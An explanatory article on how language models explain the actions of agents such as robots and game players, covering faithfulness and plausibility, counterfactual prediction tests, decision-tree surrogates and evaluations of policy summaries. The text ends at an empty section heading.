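# Using language models to explain what an agent did, and whether the explanations are true

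## Agents, policies and what makes an explanation faithful

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its situation and chooses an action. Robots, trained game players, self-driving cars and language models that operate software tools are all agents. Many agents choose their actions with neural networks, which people cannot read the way they read ordinary program code, so anyone who wants to know why a robot turned back or a car changed lanes needs another source of explanation. Researchers increasingly use large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to produce fluent text of their own. The language model, or the system built around it, serves as the explainer. A language model can write a sensible reason for almost any action, but that reason may have nothing to do with how the agent chose the action.

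### A robot vacuum and its policy

At each moment, a household robot vacuum is in some state, which includes its position, its battery charge, how full its dust bin is and how much floor remains to be cleaned. It then picks an action, such as driving on, turning or returning to its base. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. For the agents that researchers most want to explain, the policy is usually a neural network that learned by trial and error, though a simple machine's may be a page of code. *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) writes the policy as π(aₜ | sₜ), the probability that the agent takes action aₜ in state sₜ at time t. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of states and actions from one run, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on.

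Now suppose the vacuum stops halfway across the kitchen, with its battery at 35 percent, and drives back to its base. Its policy is to return to base when the charge falls below 15 percent or the bin is full, and this time the bin is full. A language model reads the record of the run and writes, "It went to recharge." That explanation is false, but the mistake is easy to make because the battery does charge once the vacuum reaches the base. Real machines also make the trip for both purposes. iRobot's *Overview of the Clean Base™ Charging Station + Automatic Dirt Disposal* describes a robot that returns in the middle of cleaning to empty its bin and recharge.

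An explanation given after the decision, like this one, is called post hoc. *LLMs for Explainable AI* (Bilal, Ebert and Lin, 2025) divides these into local explanations, which concern a single decision, and global ones, which concern a system's behaviour overall. "It went to recharge" is local, while "It goes home whenever its bin is full" is already partly global. Much of what follows depends on how far a reader may extend a local explanation to other cases.

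### What the explainer has to go on

How could the language model have got the vacuum right? That depends on its evidence, and explainers differ a good deal here.

Some methods have only records of the agent's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues use only observed states and actions, so their method works on any agent, regardless of its internals. But a trajectory shows only what the agent did, not what it would have done in other circumstances. If the battery was low on every logged trip when the bin was full, a model reading the log cannot tell which condition caused the agent's behaviour. Prompt length was also a limit. Zhang and colleagues could fit only five raw state-action pairs into a GPT-4 prompt, and their own method first condenses the agent's behaviour into a decision tree. Current models accept far longer prompts, but a longer log with the same overlap between conditions is no more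 informative about the cause.

Other explainers can run the agent. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) presents one for agents that play Crafter, an open-world survival game. It can edit the game state, run the agent's policy on the edited state and see which action results. Testing the vacuum this way takes two queries. The vacuum keeps cleaning when the explainer empties the bin and leaves the battery at 35 percent, but it still goes home when the explainer leaves the bin full and charges the battery. With a simulator, an explainer can also let the agent continue and observe the consequences. These methods require a working copy of the policy and a way to set its inputs, which a vacuum's owner or an accident investigator may well not have. The queries also show only that the action depends on the bin, not how the network computes that dependence.

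In the remaining arrangement, the agent is or contains a language model and explains its own actions, which is called self-explanation. In principle the agent has the best evidence for its explanation, since the network that writes the reason also chose the action. In practice the written reason need not draw on the computation behind the choice. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) does, however, find signs of useful self-knowledge. A self-explanation can also be written before the action rather than post hoc. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) studies driving policies that write out their reasoning before they steer. It separates functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the policy arrived at the manoeuvre. In its example, a fallen tree blocks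 the lane, and the car writes that the next lane is clear and that the line between the lanes is dashed, then changes lane. If those reasons produced the lane change, the car should drive straight on once someone edits the tree out of the image.

### Plausible, faithful, true

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers to distinguish between plausibility and faithfulness, two terms from earlier work. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the system's decision. The explanation "It went to recharge" is plausible but unfaithful.

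A faithful explanation can be useless to the person reading it. "Output 3 scored highest because input 7 exceeded 0.95" could be an exact account of the vacuum's decision, but its owner would learn nothing from it. *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (2022) presented people with a sentence of this kind, in which a small humanoid robot explains a step: "I moved straight because it has a Q-value of 1". A Q-value is the agent's learned estimate of the reward that will follow from an action. A faithful explanation can also be clear but hard to believe. If the vacuum had learned to go home whenever it crossed a dark rug, most owners would think the true explanation was nonsense. Such explanations are arguably the most valuable because they expose a fault, but a reader who judges by plausibility will reject them.

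Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement has no place in measuring faithfulness. People who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation would not need it, so asking them whether it seems right measures plausibility. Better decisions by users don't show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking cases and make better decisions, even though none of the highlights explained how the model reached its answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats utility, or whether an explanation helps people reach their goals, as separate from both plausibility and faithfulness. The distinction between plausibility and faithfulness matters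 most when somebody acts on the stated reason. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying reason to be the model's own, so a convincing but unfaithful reason may be the worst case.

Faithfulness to the policy also differs from truth about the surroundings. Suppose a hair lies across the vacuum's bin sensor, so that the sensor reads "full" while the bin is empty. "It went back because the bin was full" is false about the bin, but "it went back because the sensor read full" correctly explains the decision. A statement can also be true without explaining the decision, such as "the battery was at 35 percent and half the kitchen was still dirty." Herrera (2025), in *Making Sense of the Unsensible*, calls agreement with outside facts truthfulness and distinguishes it from faithfulness, which concerns the model's internals.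 The term hallucination, for a statement by a language model that is false or that its evidence does not support, covers both kinds of error, such as inventing a piece of furniture or inventing a reason for the decision.

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It answered yes, and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. Chen and colleagues count this explanation as factually correct. But when they asked whether it is hard to find pork belly in Casablanca, GPT-4 answered no. Fact-checking the explanation would not have revealed this inconsistency, which they found by comparing the explanation with the model's other answers.

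Faithfulness is a matter of degree. Any explanation short enough to read leaves out part of what the network computes, so the two will differ on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore call strict faithfulness a "unicorn" and suggest asking instead how faithful an explanation is, for which system and over which range of inputs. For the vacuum, "its bin was full" is a good explanation even if the policy has exceptions, but how good depends on how many there are.

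### Predicting the agent as a test

One way to measure this is simulatability, which is how well an explanation lets an observer predict what the agent will do. Predicting the action in the same situation that the explanation describes is a weak test, because the explanation may reveal the action. Chen and colleagues therefore use changed situations, or counterfactuals, and call the property counterfactual simulatability. For example, if a model answers that eagles can fly "because all birds can fly", a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. The explanation passes only if the model does give that answer.

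They score two things. Precision asks whether the implied predictions hold:

precision = implied predictions that come true ÷ all implied predictions

Situations about which the explanation implies nothing do not count either way. Generality asks how much behaviour the explanation covers, and Chen and colleagues measure it by how varied the covered situations are:

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of covered situations

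Later work has kept both measures, and *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) extends them to open-ended tasks such as writing text, where many outputs could satisfy a prediction. For an agent, the counterfactual is an edited state, and the answer is the action the policy takes there. Kim and colleagues use a language model to draw five predictions from each explanation, then run the agent to see which come true.

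We can apply that procedure to the vacuum. In the original state, the bin is full, the battery is at 35 percent, and the vacuum is in the kitchen with half the floor left to clean. Suppose also that the policy always finishes the last strip of a room before going home to empty the bin, and that neither explanation mentions this.

| Change to the state | Implied by "its bin was full" | Implied by "it went to recharge" | What the policy does |
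|---|---|---|---|
| Battery at 90% | go home | keep cleaning | go home |
| Bedroom, not kitchen | go home | go home | go home |
| Battery at 90%, bedroom | go home | keep cleaning | go home |
| Bin empty | keep cleaning | go home | keep cleaning |
| Only the last strip left | go home | go home | keep cleaning |

"Its bin was full" predicts four of the five test cases correctly, a precision of 0.8. "It went to recharge" predicts one of five, a precision of 0.2, and that one is luck, since the vacuum went home from the bedroom for a different reason. Generality is one minus the average share of the four features (bin, battery, room, floor left) on which two test states agree. Over the ten pairs in the table, it is 0.5. A more cautious explanation would be "in the kitchen, with half the floor left, a full bin sends it home", which leaves only the battery free to vary. With the battery at 90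 and at 60 percent, both predictions are correct, so precision is 1, but the two states agree on three of the four features, so generality drops to 0.25. Because an explainer can always raise precision by claiming less, neither number means much alone. For this reason, Kim and colleagues, whose faithfulness score is a form of precision, also report how informative each explanation is. They warn against reading such a score as the share of true statements in the explanation.

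Precision needs a baseline too. An observer with no explanation at all, who guesses that the vacuum will do whatever it did last time, gets three of the five right. Mayne and colleagues correct for this by asking what fraction of the possible improvement an explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For "its bin was full", this comes to (0.8 − 0.6) ÷ 0.4 = 0.5, so the explanation removes half of the observer's errors. For "it went to recharge", the result is −1, so the owner would have been better off with no explanation.

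How well an explanation predicts behavior is an imperfect measure of its faithfulness. A faithful explanation can score low because people can't use it. Chen and colleagues give the example of a printout of a network's weights, which is perfectly faithful but wouldn't help anyone predict what the network will do. An unfaithful explanation can also score high because, as Jacovi and Goldberg show, tests of this sort assume that two systems that behave alike also reason alike. A second vacuum, for example, might go home when its suction drops. A full bin always lowers the suction, so "its bin was full" predicts this vacuum's behavior just as well, until a blocked hose lowers the suction when the bin isn't full. Foutter and colleagues make the same point about driving policies, whose written reasoning can be consistent at every step while the steering comes from a pathway that bypasses it. Failed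 predictions are therefore strong evidence against an explanation, while successful ones support it only over the range of states tested.

Even so, prediction tests can detect unfaithful explanations that readers miss. Chen and colleagues had people rate the plausibility of explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and found almost no correlation between plausibility and precision (0.012), although the raters agreed moderately with one another (0.388). Those models are old, but the gap between how good explanations sound and how faithful they are has not closed. In Kim and colleagues' tests, a plain language model with no tools for examining the agent scored 0.99 for fluency and 0.14 for faithfulness.

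### Templates and borrowed reasons

Robots and other agents could explain their behavior in words before language models were used for the task. *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) presents robots that describe their own policies and answer their human coworkers' questions. According to *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020), a programmer supplies the system with a set of yes-or-no tests on the robot's state, each with a phrase attached. When someone asks when the robot takes a certain action, the system finds the states in which it does so, looks for a compact combination of tests that identifies those states, and inserts their phrases into a fixed template. *WHY* (2017) applies a similar idea to a robot navigator whose controller consists of separate "Advisors", each of which scores the possible moves. The program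 converts the scores of the Advisors responsible for a move into stock phrases and combines them into a sentence. The resulting explanations are stiff and can express only what the designers foresaw. But unlike in free-form text, each phrase traces back to a quantity that took part in the decision.

A second line of work collected human explanations and trained a network to imitate them. For *Rationalization* (2017), 12 people thought aloud while playing the arcade game Frogger, in which a frog crosses a road and a river, and the researchers turned their remarks into a grammar that generated training sentences. In *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues dropped the grammar and used the players' own words. Their version of the game paused for ten seconds after every move and switched on the microphone so that the player could explain the move. A network then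 learned to translate a game state and an action into a sentence, such as "I had to move back so that I do not fall off." Such a sentence gives the reason a person would have had for the software agent's move. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that these rationales, as they call them, need not reveal how the agent really decides. Jacovi and Goldberg use generators of this type as their example of plausibility without any guarantee of faithfulness.

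Large language models removed the need for the templates and large collections of human explanations used in the two earlier approaches. Zhang and colleagues needed only a description of the task, a few worked examples and some representation of the agent's behaviour. Free-form text also lets users ask their own questions. An owner can ask why the vacuum ignored the crumbs by the door, or what it would have done with an empty bin, and get a specific answer. Whether that answer is better founded than "it went to recharge" still depends on what the explainer has to work with. If it has only the log, it has to guess what the vacuum would have done with an empty bin, but if it can run the policy, it can find out.

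## Explaining one action from a decision tree

A language model that works from a log has to find the pattern in an agent's behaviour and put it into words at the same time. Zhang Xi-Jia and colleagues separate these tasks by first building a simple copy of the agent, called a surrogate model, and then having the language model describe the copy. They sketched the method in September 2023 and tested it at more length two months later in *Understanding Your Agent* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023). *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account.

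### Copying the policy into a tree

The copy is a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action. The robot vacuum's policy needs only two tests, so a person can follow its tree by eye. The first test is whether the bin is full. If it is, the vacuum goes home. If not, the second test is whether the charge is below 15 percent. If it is, the vacuum goes home, and otherwise it keeps cleaning.

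Zhang and colleagues fit the tree to the agent by imitation, and write the aim as

π̂ = arg min_{π ∈ Π} E_{s\*, a\* ∼ π\*} [ L(s\*, a\*, π) ]

Here π\* is the agent's policy, s\* is a state, and a\* is the action the agent takes in that state. Π is the set of trees to choose from, L is a penalty for failing to reproduce the agent's action, and E is an average over states. π̂ is the tree with the lowest average penalty.

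The choice of states in that average matters, because a tree that learns only from the agent's own runs can match those runs well and still fail when it acts by itself. Suppose the copied vacuum turns a little late at a table leg and ends up under the sofa, where the original never went. It has no examples from there, so it picks a poor action, which takes it somewhere even less familiar. DAgger, an algorithm that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, corrects for this in rounds. In each round, the tree acts for a while, and the original agent supplies the action it would have taken in each state the tree reached. The algorithm adds these pairs to the training data and fits the tree again.

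The claim that the method works from observed states and actions alone is only partly right. DAgger never looks at the agent's internals, but it does need the agent's action in states that the tree reached. An owner with a month of logs can't get those actions without a working copy of the policy that accepts new inputs. In the September 2023 version, Zhang and colleagues only fitted the tree to a sample of the agent's runs. That version would work on a log, but it would inherit the log's limitations, such as the overlap between a full bin and a low battery. DAgger helps with this only if the tree's own runs happen to include one condition without the other.

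### From a path to a sentence

The explainer builds the tree once for each agent. When somebody asks about a particular action, it follows the tree from the first test to that action and records each test and its answer. In the paper's notation, this decision path is dp = Path(π̂, sₜ), where sₜ is the state in which the agent took the action. For the vacuum that stopped halfway across the kitchen, the path is a single line, "the bin is full". This line gives a language model no basis for writing that the vacuum went to recharge.

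A path lists every test on the way to the action, whether or not its answer mattered. If the tree had tested the battery first, the path would have had two lines, "the charge is not below 15 percent" and "the bin is full", although the charge made no difference to the action. The language model has to work out which tests mattered, and this is hard with larger trees. One path that Zhang and colleagues print, from the search-and-rescue game described below, has 32 lines, and 18 of them only name a room that one of the two agents is not in.

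Fixed templates turn the path into sentences like these, which go into a prompt with four parts. The first describes the game and corrects GPT-4, which by default reversed the game's north and south and assumed that rubble blocks movement. The second explains what the path represents and warns that the agent may not be acting optimally. The third gives three worked examples by a human expert, and the fourth contains the path and the action to explain. The language model needs no retraining, so the procedure works with any model that can follow a prompt.

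Explaining the 32-line path still required the expert to interpret it. The engineer moves east, and the expert writes that it is probably heading for the rubble in room (2, 2). But the path also refers to rubble in room (3, 4). The expert sensibly assumed the engineer was heading for the nearer rubble, but that assumption isn't in the tree.

### An engineer moves east

The game has a grid of 20 rooms and two agents. The engineer can clear rubble and the medic can rescue victims, some of whom are under the rubble. Each agent sees only the room it is in, but both remember every room that either has visited.

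Zhang and colleagues wrote three behaviours for these agents. An exploring agent visits every room before it goes back for rubble or victims. A rescuing agent deals with rubble and victims as soon as it finds them. The third kind ignores both and moves in a fixed pattern. (The 2023 papers use other names for the first two than the 2025 paper, but the behaviours are the same.)

In the example Zhang and colleagues use to introduce the method, the engineer is in room (1, 0) and moves one room east. An exploring engineer would make this move to get closer to an unexplored room, and a rescuing engineer would make it to get closer to some rubble. Their next moves would differ, but you can't tell from the map which of them made this one.

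The two decision paths show which behaviour the engineer is following. The path for the rescuing engineer consists mostly of tests for rubble, and the path for the exploring engineer consists mostly of tests for whether rooms have been explored. The language model can therefore write "it is looking for rubble to clear" for the first and "it is exploring" for the second. The tree adds no information about the move itself, but it summarises what the agent did in many other states, including those where the two behaviours lead to different actions.

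Part of this inference relies on which features the path doesn't test. The exploring engineer's path contains no test for rubble, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that the engineer is ignoring rubble it can see. In their first version, they prompted GPT-4 to reason the same way. When a user then asked why the medic hadn't considered the victim in room (2, 2), GPT-4 answered that either the observation had missed the victim or the medic had left it out of its decision, which could be a flaw in the medic. This kind of conclusion may be wrong about the policy even when it fits the tree, because a tree that tests one feature doesn't need a second that predicts the action no better. For the vacuum that goes home on low suction, the tree may test only the bin. An explainer that assumes the policy ignores every untested feature would then report that suction plays no part.

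### How often the explanations were right

Because the behaviours were hand-written, Zhang and colleagues knew what each agent was doing and why, so a human expert could grade GPT-4's explanations against the truth. The expert checked whether GPT-4 had correctly identified the strategy (exploring or rescuing), the category of goal (an unexplored room, rubble or a victim) and the exact goal. For example, if GPT-4 wrote that the engineer was heading for rubble in room (0, 4), but the engineer instead cleared rubble in room (1, 1), the explanation would have the right category but the wrong goal.

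The expert graded 20 explanations for each combination of agent, situation and method, ten about the medic and ten about the engineer. In long-term situations the agent was still more than one step from its goal, and in short-term ones it was about to reach it. Ambiguous situations were like the engineer's move east. There were two baselines. One gave GPT-4 a sample of raw state-action records in place of the tree path, and the other gave it no record of the agent's behaviour at all, only the current observation. For the exploring agent, Zhang and colleagues report these accuracies:

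| Situation | Graded on | Tree path | Raw records | No record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term | strategy | 90% | 40% | 20% |
| | category | 75% | 5% | 30% |
| | exact goal | 25% | 5% | 15% |
| Short-term | strategy | 100% | 70% | 40% |
| | category | 100% | 95% | 90% |
| | exact goal | 70% | 95% | 90% |
| Ambiguous | strategy | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| | category | 80% | 0% | 5% |
| | exact goal | 35% | 0% | 0% |

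In ambiguous situations, GPT-4 recognised the exploring strategy 18 times out of 20 when given the tree path, and never with either baseline. That difference is far too large to be chance, even with so few cases.

It was much worse at naming the room. In ambiguous situations it got the exact goal in 7 of 20 cases, so more than half of these explanations gave the right strategy but the wrong destination. This is probably because a path, like the 32-line one, can mention several rooms that fit the strategy without showing which one the agent is heading for. A reader of "the engineer is exploring and wants to reach room (3, 1)" should trust the strategy much more than the room.

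The paper's summary is more favourable to the tree path than its table is. The summary says the path was more accurate in every category except long-term situations with the rescuing agent, where raw records were slightly ahead (75 percent against 70 for strategy). In the table, the path was also less accurate on the exploring agent's short-term goals, at 70 percent against 95 for raw records. That five-case difference could be chance (Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.09), though the baseline with no record also reached 90 percent. A simple explanation is that the goal in a short-term situation is one step away, so a model that can see the whole map can name it without knowing anything about the agent. With no record, GPT-4 identified the strategy in only 40 percent of these cases but named the right room in 90 percent.

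The prompts also weaken the comparison. In the search-and-rescue tests, the prompt that came with the tree path warned GPT-4 that the agent might not be acting optimally. The baseline prompts that Zhang and colleagues print contain no such warning. They also present the map as rows of ones and zeros, because a single observation took about 1,200 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) in full sentences and 440 in numerical form. The prompts therefore differed in evidence, format and warning. The tree probably accounts for most of the difference in results, since the warning alone cannot reveal what an agent is looking for. But the warning might help a model whose explanations otherwise assume sensible behaviour, and the experiment can't show how much.

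In a broader comparison, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o rank explanations from the three methods against a reference text generated from the agent's known behaviour, with 100 samples for each setting. They added two games, Pacman and BabyAI (a grid world where the agent has to find a red ball among distractors), and tested GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Starling as well as GPT-4. The tree path ranked first most often in nearly every setting, and small models seemed to gain the most from it. When explanations of the rescuing agent were ranked for correctness, the tree path came first in 68 percent of cases with Starling and 50 percent with GPT-4. Rewording the prompts changed the results little.

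GPT-4's explanations of Pacman were also an exception. The no-record explanations ranked first for correctness in 40 percent of cases, and the tree-path explanations in 32 percent. Pacman's state is much simpler, with a handful of facts about nearby walls, ghosts and food, so a model can follow it without a tree. That could explain the result, as could the warning about non-optimal behaviour, which all three Pacman prompts included.

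### The model's default guess

The baselines never recognised the exploring agent in ambiguous situations, although one might expect them to guess right about half the time. GPT-4 had been told that this was a search-and-rescue game with a medic and an engineer, and it assumed that the agents were rescuing. When the agent was in fact rescuing, GPT-4 named the right strategy in 60 percent of ambiguous cases with raw records and in 70 percent with no record, because it was giving much the same answer for both agents.

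A score of 70 percent is therefore almost no evidence of how well GPT-4 understood the agent. Averaged over the two agents, the no-record baseline scored 35 percent on strategy in ambiguous situations, which is worse than chance, while explanations based on the tree path scored 90 percent. Anyone who had tested only the rescuing agent would have concluded that GPT-4 could explain it fairly well without any evidence. This problem can arise in any test of an explainer, because an explainer that describes what a sensible person would do will look accurate whenever the agent behaves that way.

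The fixed-pattern agent was a check for this, since it has no goal to explain. In 80 percent of cases, GPT-4 identified from the tree path that the agent was ignoring rubble and victims. It did so in 5 percent of cases with raw records and in no cases without a record.

People bring the same expectation to the game. In a small study, Zhang and colleagues gave ten participants an explanation and five minutes to ask follow-up questions in a chat window. The participants often assumed that the agent would go straight for rubble and victims. They found the chat unnecessary when the agent did this, and helpful when it explored instead. The false explanations that the model tends to give are therefore easier to believe, because they match what readers already expect.

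Zhang and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to predict the agent's next action from the explanation it had just written. For the exploring agent in ambiguous situations, GPT-4 was right in 90 percent of cases with the tree path, 5 percent with raw records and 30 percent with no record. But a path contains only the tests behind the current action. When the rescuing agent was about to complete a goal, the path contained little information about the next action, and GPT-4 was right in 40 percent of cases, compared with 75 percent with raw records.

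For the fixed-pattern agent, explanations from raw records almost never identified the strategy, yet they predicted the next action in 65 percent of cases, compared with 40 percent for explanations from the tree path. GPT-4 had inferred from the records that the agent moves north and south. Combined with the fact that an agent in the northernmost row can't go further north, this was enough to predict many moves without identifying the reason for them.

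### Hallucination

The expert also looked for hallucinations, and the November 2023 paper gives the rates as numbers. Across all seven combinations of agent and situation, between 0 and 15 percent of explanations from the tree path contained one, compared with 12 to 60 percent of those written with no record. Four of the seven are enough to show how raw records compare:

| Agent and situation | Tree path | Raw records | No record |
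|---|---|---|---|
| Rescuing, ambiguous | 5% | 38% | 32% |
| Exploring, long-term | 15% | 50% | 60% |
| Exploring, short-term | 8% | 38% | 32% |
| Fixed pattern | 5% | 57% | 30% |

In three of these rows, GPT-4 hallucinated more when it had examples of the agent's behaviour than when it had none. Zhang and colleagues think this is because GPT-4 made fewer specific claims without any record, so it had fewer chances to be wrong. Its explanations were also less accurate about the agent without a record. The first version reports the same for the fixed-pattern agent, in a test of 30 explanations in total. A few raw records seem to lead the model to make specific claims without giving it enough information to get them right.

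A low hallucination rate does not show that explanations are faithful. When the expert graded explanations of the exploring agent in ambiguous situations, 22 percent of those written without a record contained a hallucination, but 100 percent named the wrong strategy. With the tree path, 15 percent contained a hallucination and 65 percent named a wrong goal. So the hallucination count must have left out many explanations that were wrong about the agent's reasons. It mostly measures whether the model invented facts, such as rubble in an empty room, and a model can avoid that by saying less. This is the same trade-off as between precision and generality. Zhang and colleagues also found no significant correlation between hallucination and failed predictions of the next action.

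### How old the results are

The main paper is dated 2025, but its expert-graded accuracies are identical to those reported in November 2023, so they describe the GPT-4 of that year. The 2025 paper adds two games, three other language models (GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Starling, all from 2023 or earlier), an automated ranking and a study of 29 readers.

Newer models would surely change some of these numbers. The raw-record baseline is the most likely to improve, because sampled records can contain evidence of the agent's strategy, such as an engineer walking past rubble, and a model that can reason about thousands of records might well find it. The tree would then save effort without adding much accuracy. In the no-record baseline, even a perfect reasoner could only guess in an ambiguous situation, because the current observation and action fit both strategies by design. A better model might at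 least write that it can't tell, which would be better than a confident wrong answer.

### Where the tree and the policy part ways

An explanation of this kind can be wrong because the tree misrepresents the policy or because the language model misrepresents the tree. The fixed-pattern agent isolates the second problem, because its tree reproduced the agent's action every time. GPT-4 still missed the strategy in a fifth of its explanations for this agent.

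Zhang and colleagues ran each tree for 5,000 episodes and counted how often it chose the same action as the agent. Among the exploring agents, the tree agreed with the engineer in 83 percent of cases and with the medic in 88 percent. Among the rescuing agents, it agreed with the engineer in 96 percent and with the medic in 87 percent. Agreement was 78 percent in Pacman and 75 percent in BabyAI. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to memory, since the tree's only input is the current state. A vacuum that turns left because it turned right at the last wall would cause the same problem, unless the state included its last turn.

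When the tree's action differs from the agent's, the system produces no explanation. This is sensible, because a path that leads to a different action could hardly explain the agent's. But roughly a quarter of the agent's actions in BabyAI would go unexplained, and those are likely to be the ones where the agent did something unusual. The accuracies for the tree path also cover only actions that the tree got right. Even when the two actions match, that is modest evidence that the path gives the agent's reason, especially in a game with only four directions to move in.

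The graded agents were also easy for a decision tree to copy. Zhang and colleagues needed to know the agents' reasons to grade the explanations, so they used agents that follow a few hand-written rules, and a decision tree copies rules like these best. A neural network might instead weigh dozens of features at once without following any such rule. A tree could still imitate its actions, but "it prioritises exploring" might then describe the tree better than the network. We can't tell from the expert grades how often this would happen.

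The tree also needs structured inputs, meaning named features such as "room (2, 2) contains rubble", so it cannot work on camera images. Zhang and colleagues suggest first extracting such features from the image with another component, but the explanation would then depend on that component too. Either way, the path can include only features that somebody chose to define, much like the older template systems. If the vacuum turns back at dark rugs and nobody included the colour of the floor, the tree will use some other feature that happens to correlate with it. Zhang and colleagues expect the method to suit broad statements, such as that a robot went to the kitchen, better than detailed ones about its motor commands. They also expect it to work only in domains where the language model already has some background knowledge.

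### Faithful enough to be useful

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations may not represent how the agent actually decided, a limitation they see in all post hoc methods. They argue that an explanation need only be "faithful enough to be *useful*", and that how faithful it must be depends on its purpose and audience. They also argue that people understand other people, pets and robots through rough mental models, and can plan around them even when the models are wrong about the underlying process.

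This is a good argument when the explanation is for somebody who works alongside the agent. A medic who learns that the engineer is exploring knows not to wait beside the rubble, whether or not anything in the engineer's network corresponds to "exploring". The argument also fits Jacovi and Goldberg's view that faithfulness is a matter of degree. It can be tested, because an explanation that is useful in this sense should help people predict the agent, as the explanations in the 29-person study did.

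The argument is much weaker for someone trying to find out what went wrong. Suppose the engineer passes a room with a trapped victim because of a rare fault in its network. The tree is the copy with the lowest average penalty, and a state that occurs once in several thousand episodes adds almost nothing to that average, so fitting the tree does little to make it match the network in that state. If the tree happens to choose the same action, the language model will explain the fault as part of the engineer's usual strategy, and an investigator would conclude that the engineer was exploring.

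The coworker and the investigator would receive the same sentence, which wouldn't show the investigator whether the tree agrees with the policy in that state. An agreement rate for similar states would help, but Zhang and colleagues report only averages over whole runs. An investigator with a working copy of the policy could skip the tree and query the policy directly, as Kim and colleagues do. Whoever built the tree could do the same, since DAgger requires such a copy.

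## Explaining a whole strategy and training the explainer

An explanation of one move may be enough for the engineer's teammate, but someone deciding whether to deploy the engineer needs to know what it does in general, when it fails and which goal it puts first when two conflict. Researchers have tried to explain this with written summaries of many runs and with graphs of an agent's habits that people can query. Others still explain single decisions, but with a language model trained specifically for the task.

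### From fifty episodes to a few sentences

*From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) presents SySLLM, a method that has a language model summarise an agent's whole policy. It starts with complete runs, or episodes. Hand-written rules, called the captioner, turn each observation into a sentence such as "The agent is facing a locked door with a key to the left", and each action into a phrase such as "move forward". These captions go into a prompt with a description of the task and a request for a concise summary. The model was GPT-4 Turbo, which was already old when the paper appeared.

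If the captions don't fit into one prompt, SySLLM splits them into batches, and the model summarises each batch and then summarises the summaries. It needed this for Crafter, where Admoni and colleagues used 5 long episodes per agent. They used 50 episodes per agent for MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds with keys, doors and obstacles.

The model writes something different each time, so SySLLM asks for several candidate summaries. Admoni and colleagues call the outcome a consensus, but nothing merges the candidates. Another model converts each summary Tᵢ into a vector φ(Tᵢ), and SySLLM measures how far each of the K vectors lies from their average c:

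dᵢ = ‖φ(Tᵢ) − c‖

It keeps one candidate from the middle of this ranking. With four candidates, it keeps the second closest to the average. The idea is that summaries near the average are general and those farther away are more specific, so one from the middle is a compromise. This does not check the summary against the episodes. If most candidates contain the same false claim, the average moves towards it.

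### What the experts agreed with

Six graduate students who had trained such agents served as experts. They watched a two-minute video of each agent they were assigned and wrote their own summary of it. Admoni and colleagues split all the summaries into single claims and compared them, giving half credit for partial matches. On average over eight agents, SySLLM's summaries covered 84 percent of the experts' claims, and the experts accepted 84 percent of SySLLM's claims. Admoni and colleagues call the second figure precision, but it counts accepted claims rather than correct predictions. All the experts rejected the claim that one agent "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles".

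These results are good evidence that SySLLM can describe visible behaviour, but much weaker evidence that it can identify the agents' reasons, because the experts had only watched the agents too. One of the Crafter agents picks every action uniformly at random. SySLLM wrote that this agent had a "poor survival strategy", failed to learn from its mistakes and behaved predictably. None of the six points that Admoni and colleagues print from the summary mentions that the agent acts at random. Yet the experts accepted 93 percent of the summary's claims, more than for any other agent. The claims fit the video, since the agent runs out of food and tries to make tools without the materials. But they describe a player trying to survive and doing it badly, and a developer who believed them might look for a fault in the agent's training, although the agent was never trained.

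Admoni and colleagues also compare the claims with performance statistics, which is a weak test. They cite an agent's 93 percent success rate as support for the claim that it turns towards the nearest key or door, but an agent could open the door that often in many ways. In the same table, they cite a 100 percent success rate as support for the claim that an agent "jumps" a gap in a strip of lava. MiniGrid has no jump action, and the agent walks through the gap.

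### Preference and recognition

In a separate study, 192 people watched a two-minute video of a MiniGrid agent and then compared SySLLM's text with a highlight video made of short clips that an algorithm picks for importance and variety. Participants rated the text better on all eight scales, and 75.5 percent preferred it.

Admoni and colleagues also tested whether the explanations helped people recognise an agent. Participants either read a text or watched a highlight video, then picked the matching agent from three short clips. Both groups did better than chance, with no significant difference between them. For one agent, which could see only nearby squares, people who read the text were significantly more confident than those who watched the video, but not significantly more accurate.

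So the study measured preference and recognition separately, and the experts judged the claims separately from both. But it did not test whether people preferred the more accurate summaries or noticed false claims. One participant commented that the agent "seems to turn random corners" in the video and that the summary "explains why". GPT-4 Turbo had seen only captions of what the agent observed and did, so any reason it gave for those turns was a guess. Admoni (2026) acknowledges in *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents* that faithfulness gets harder to judge as summaries become more abstract and fluent.

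### A graph of the agent's habits

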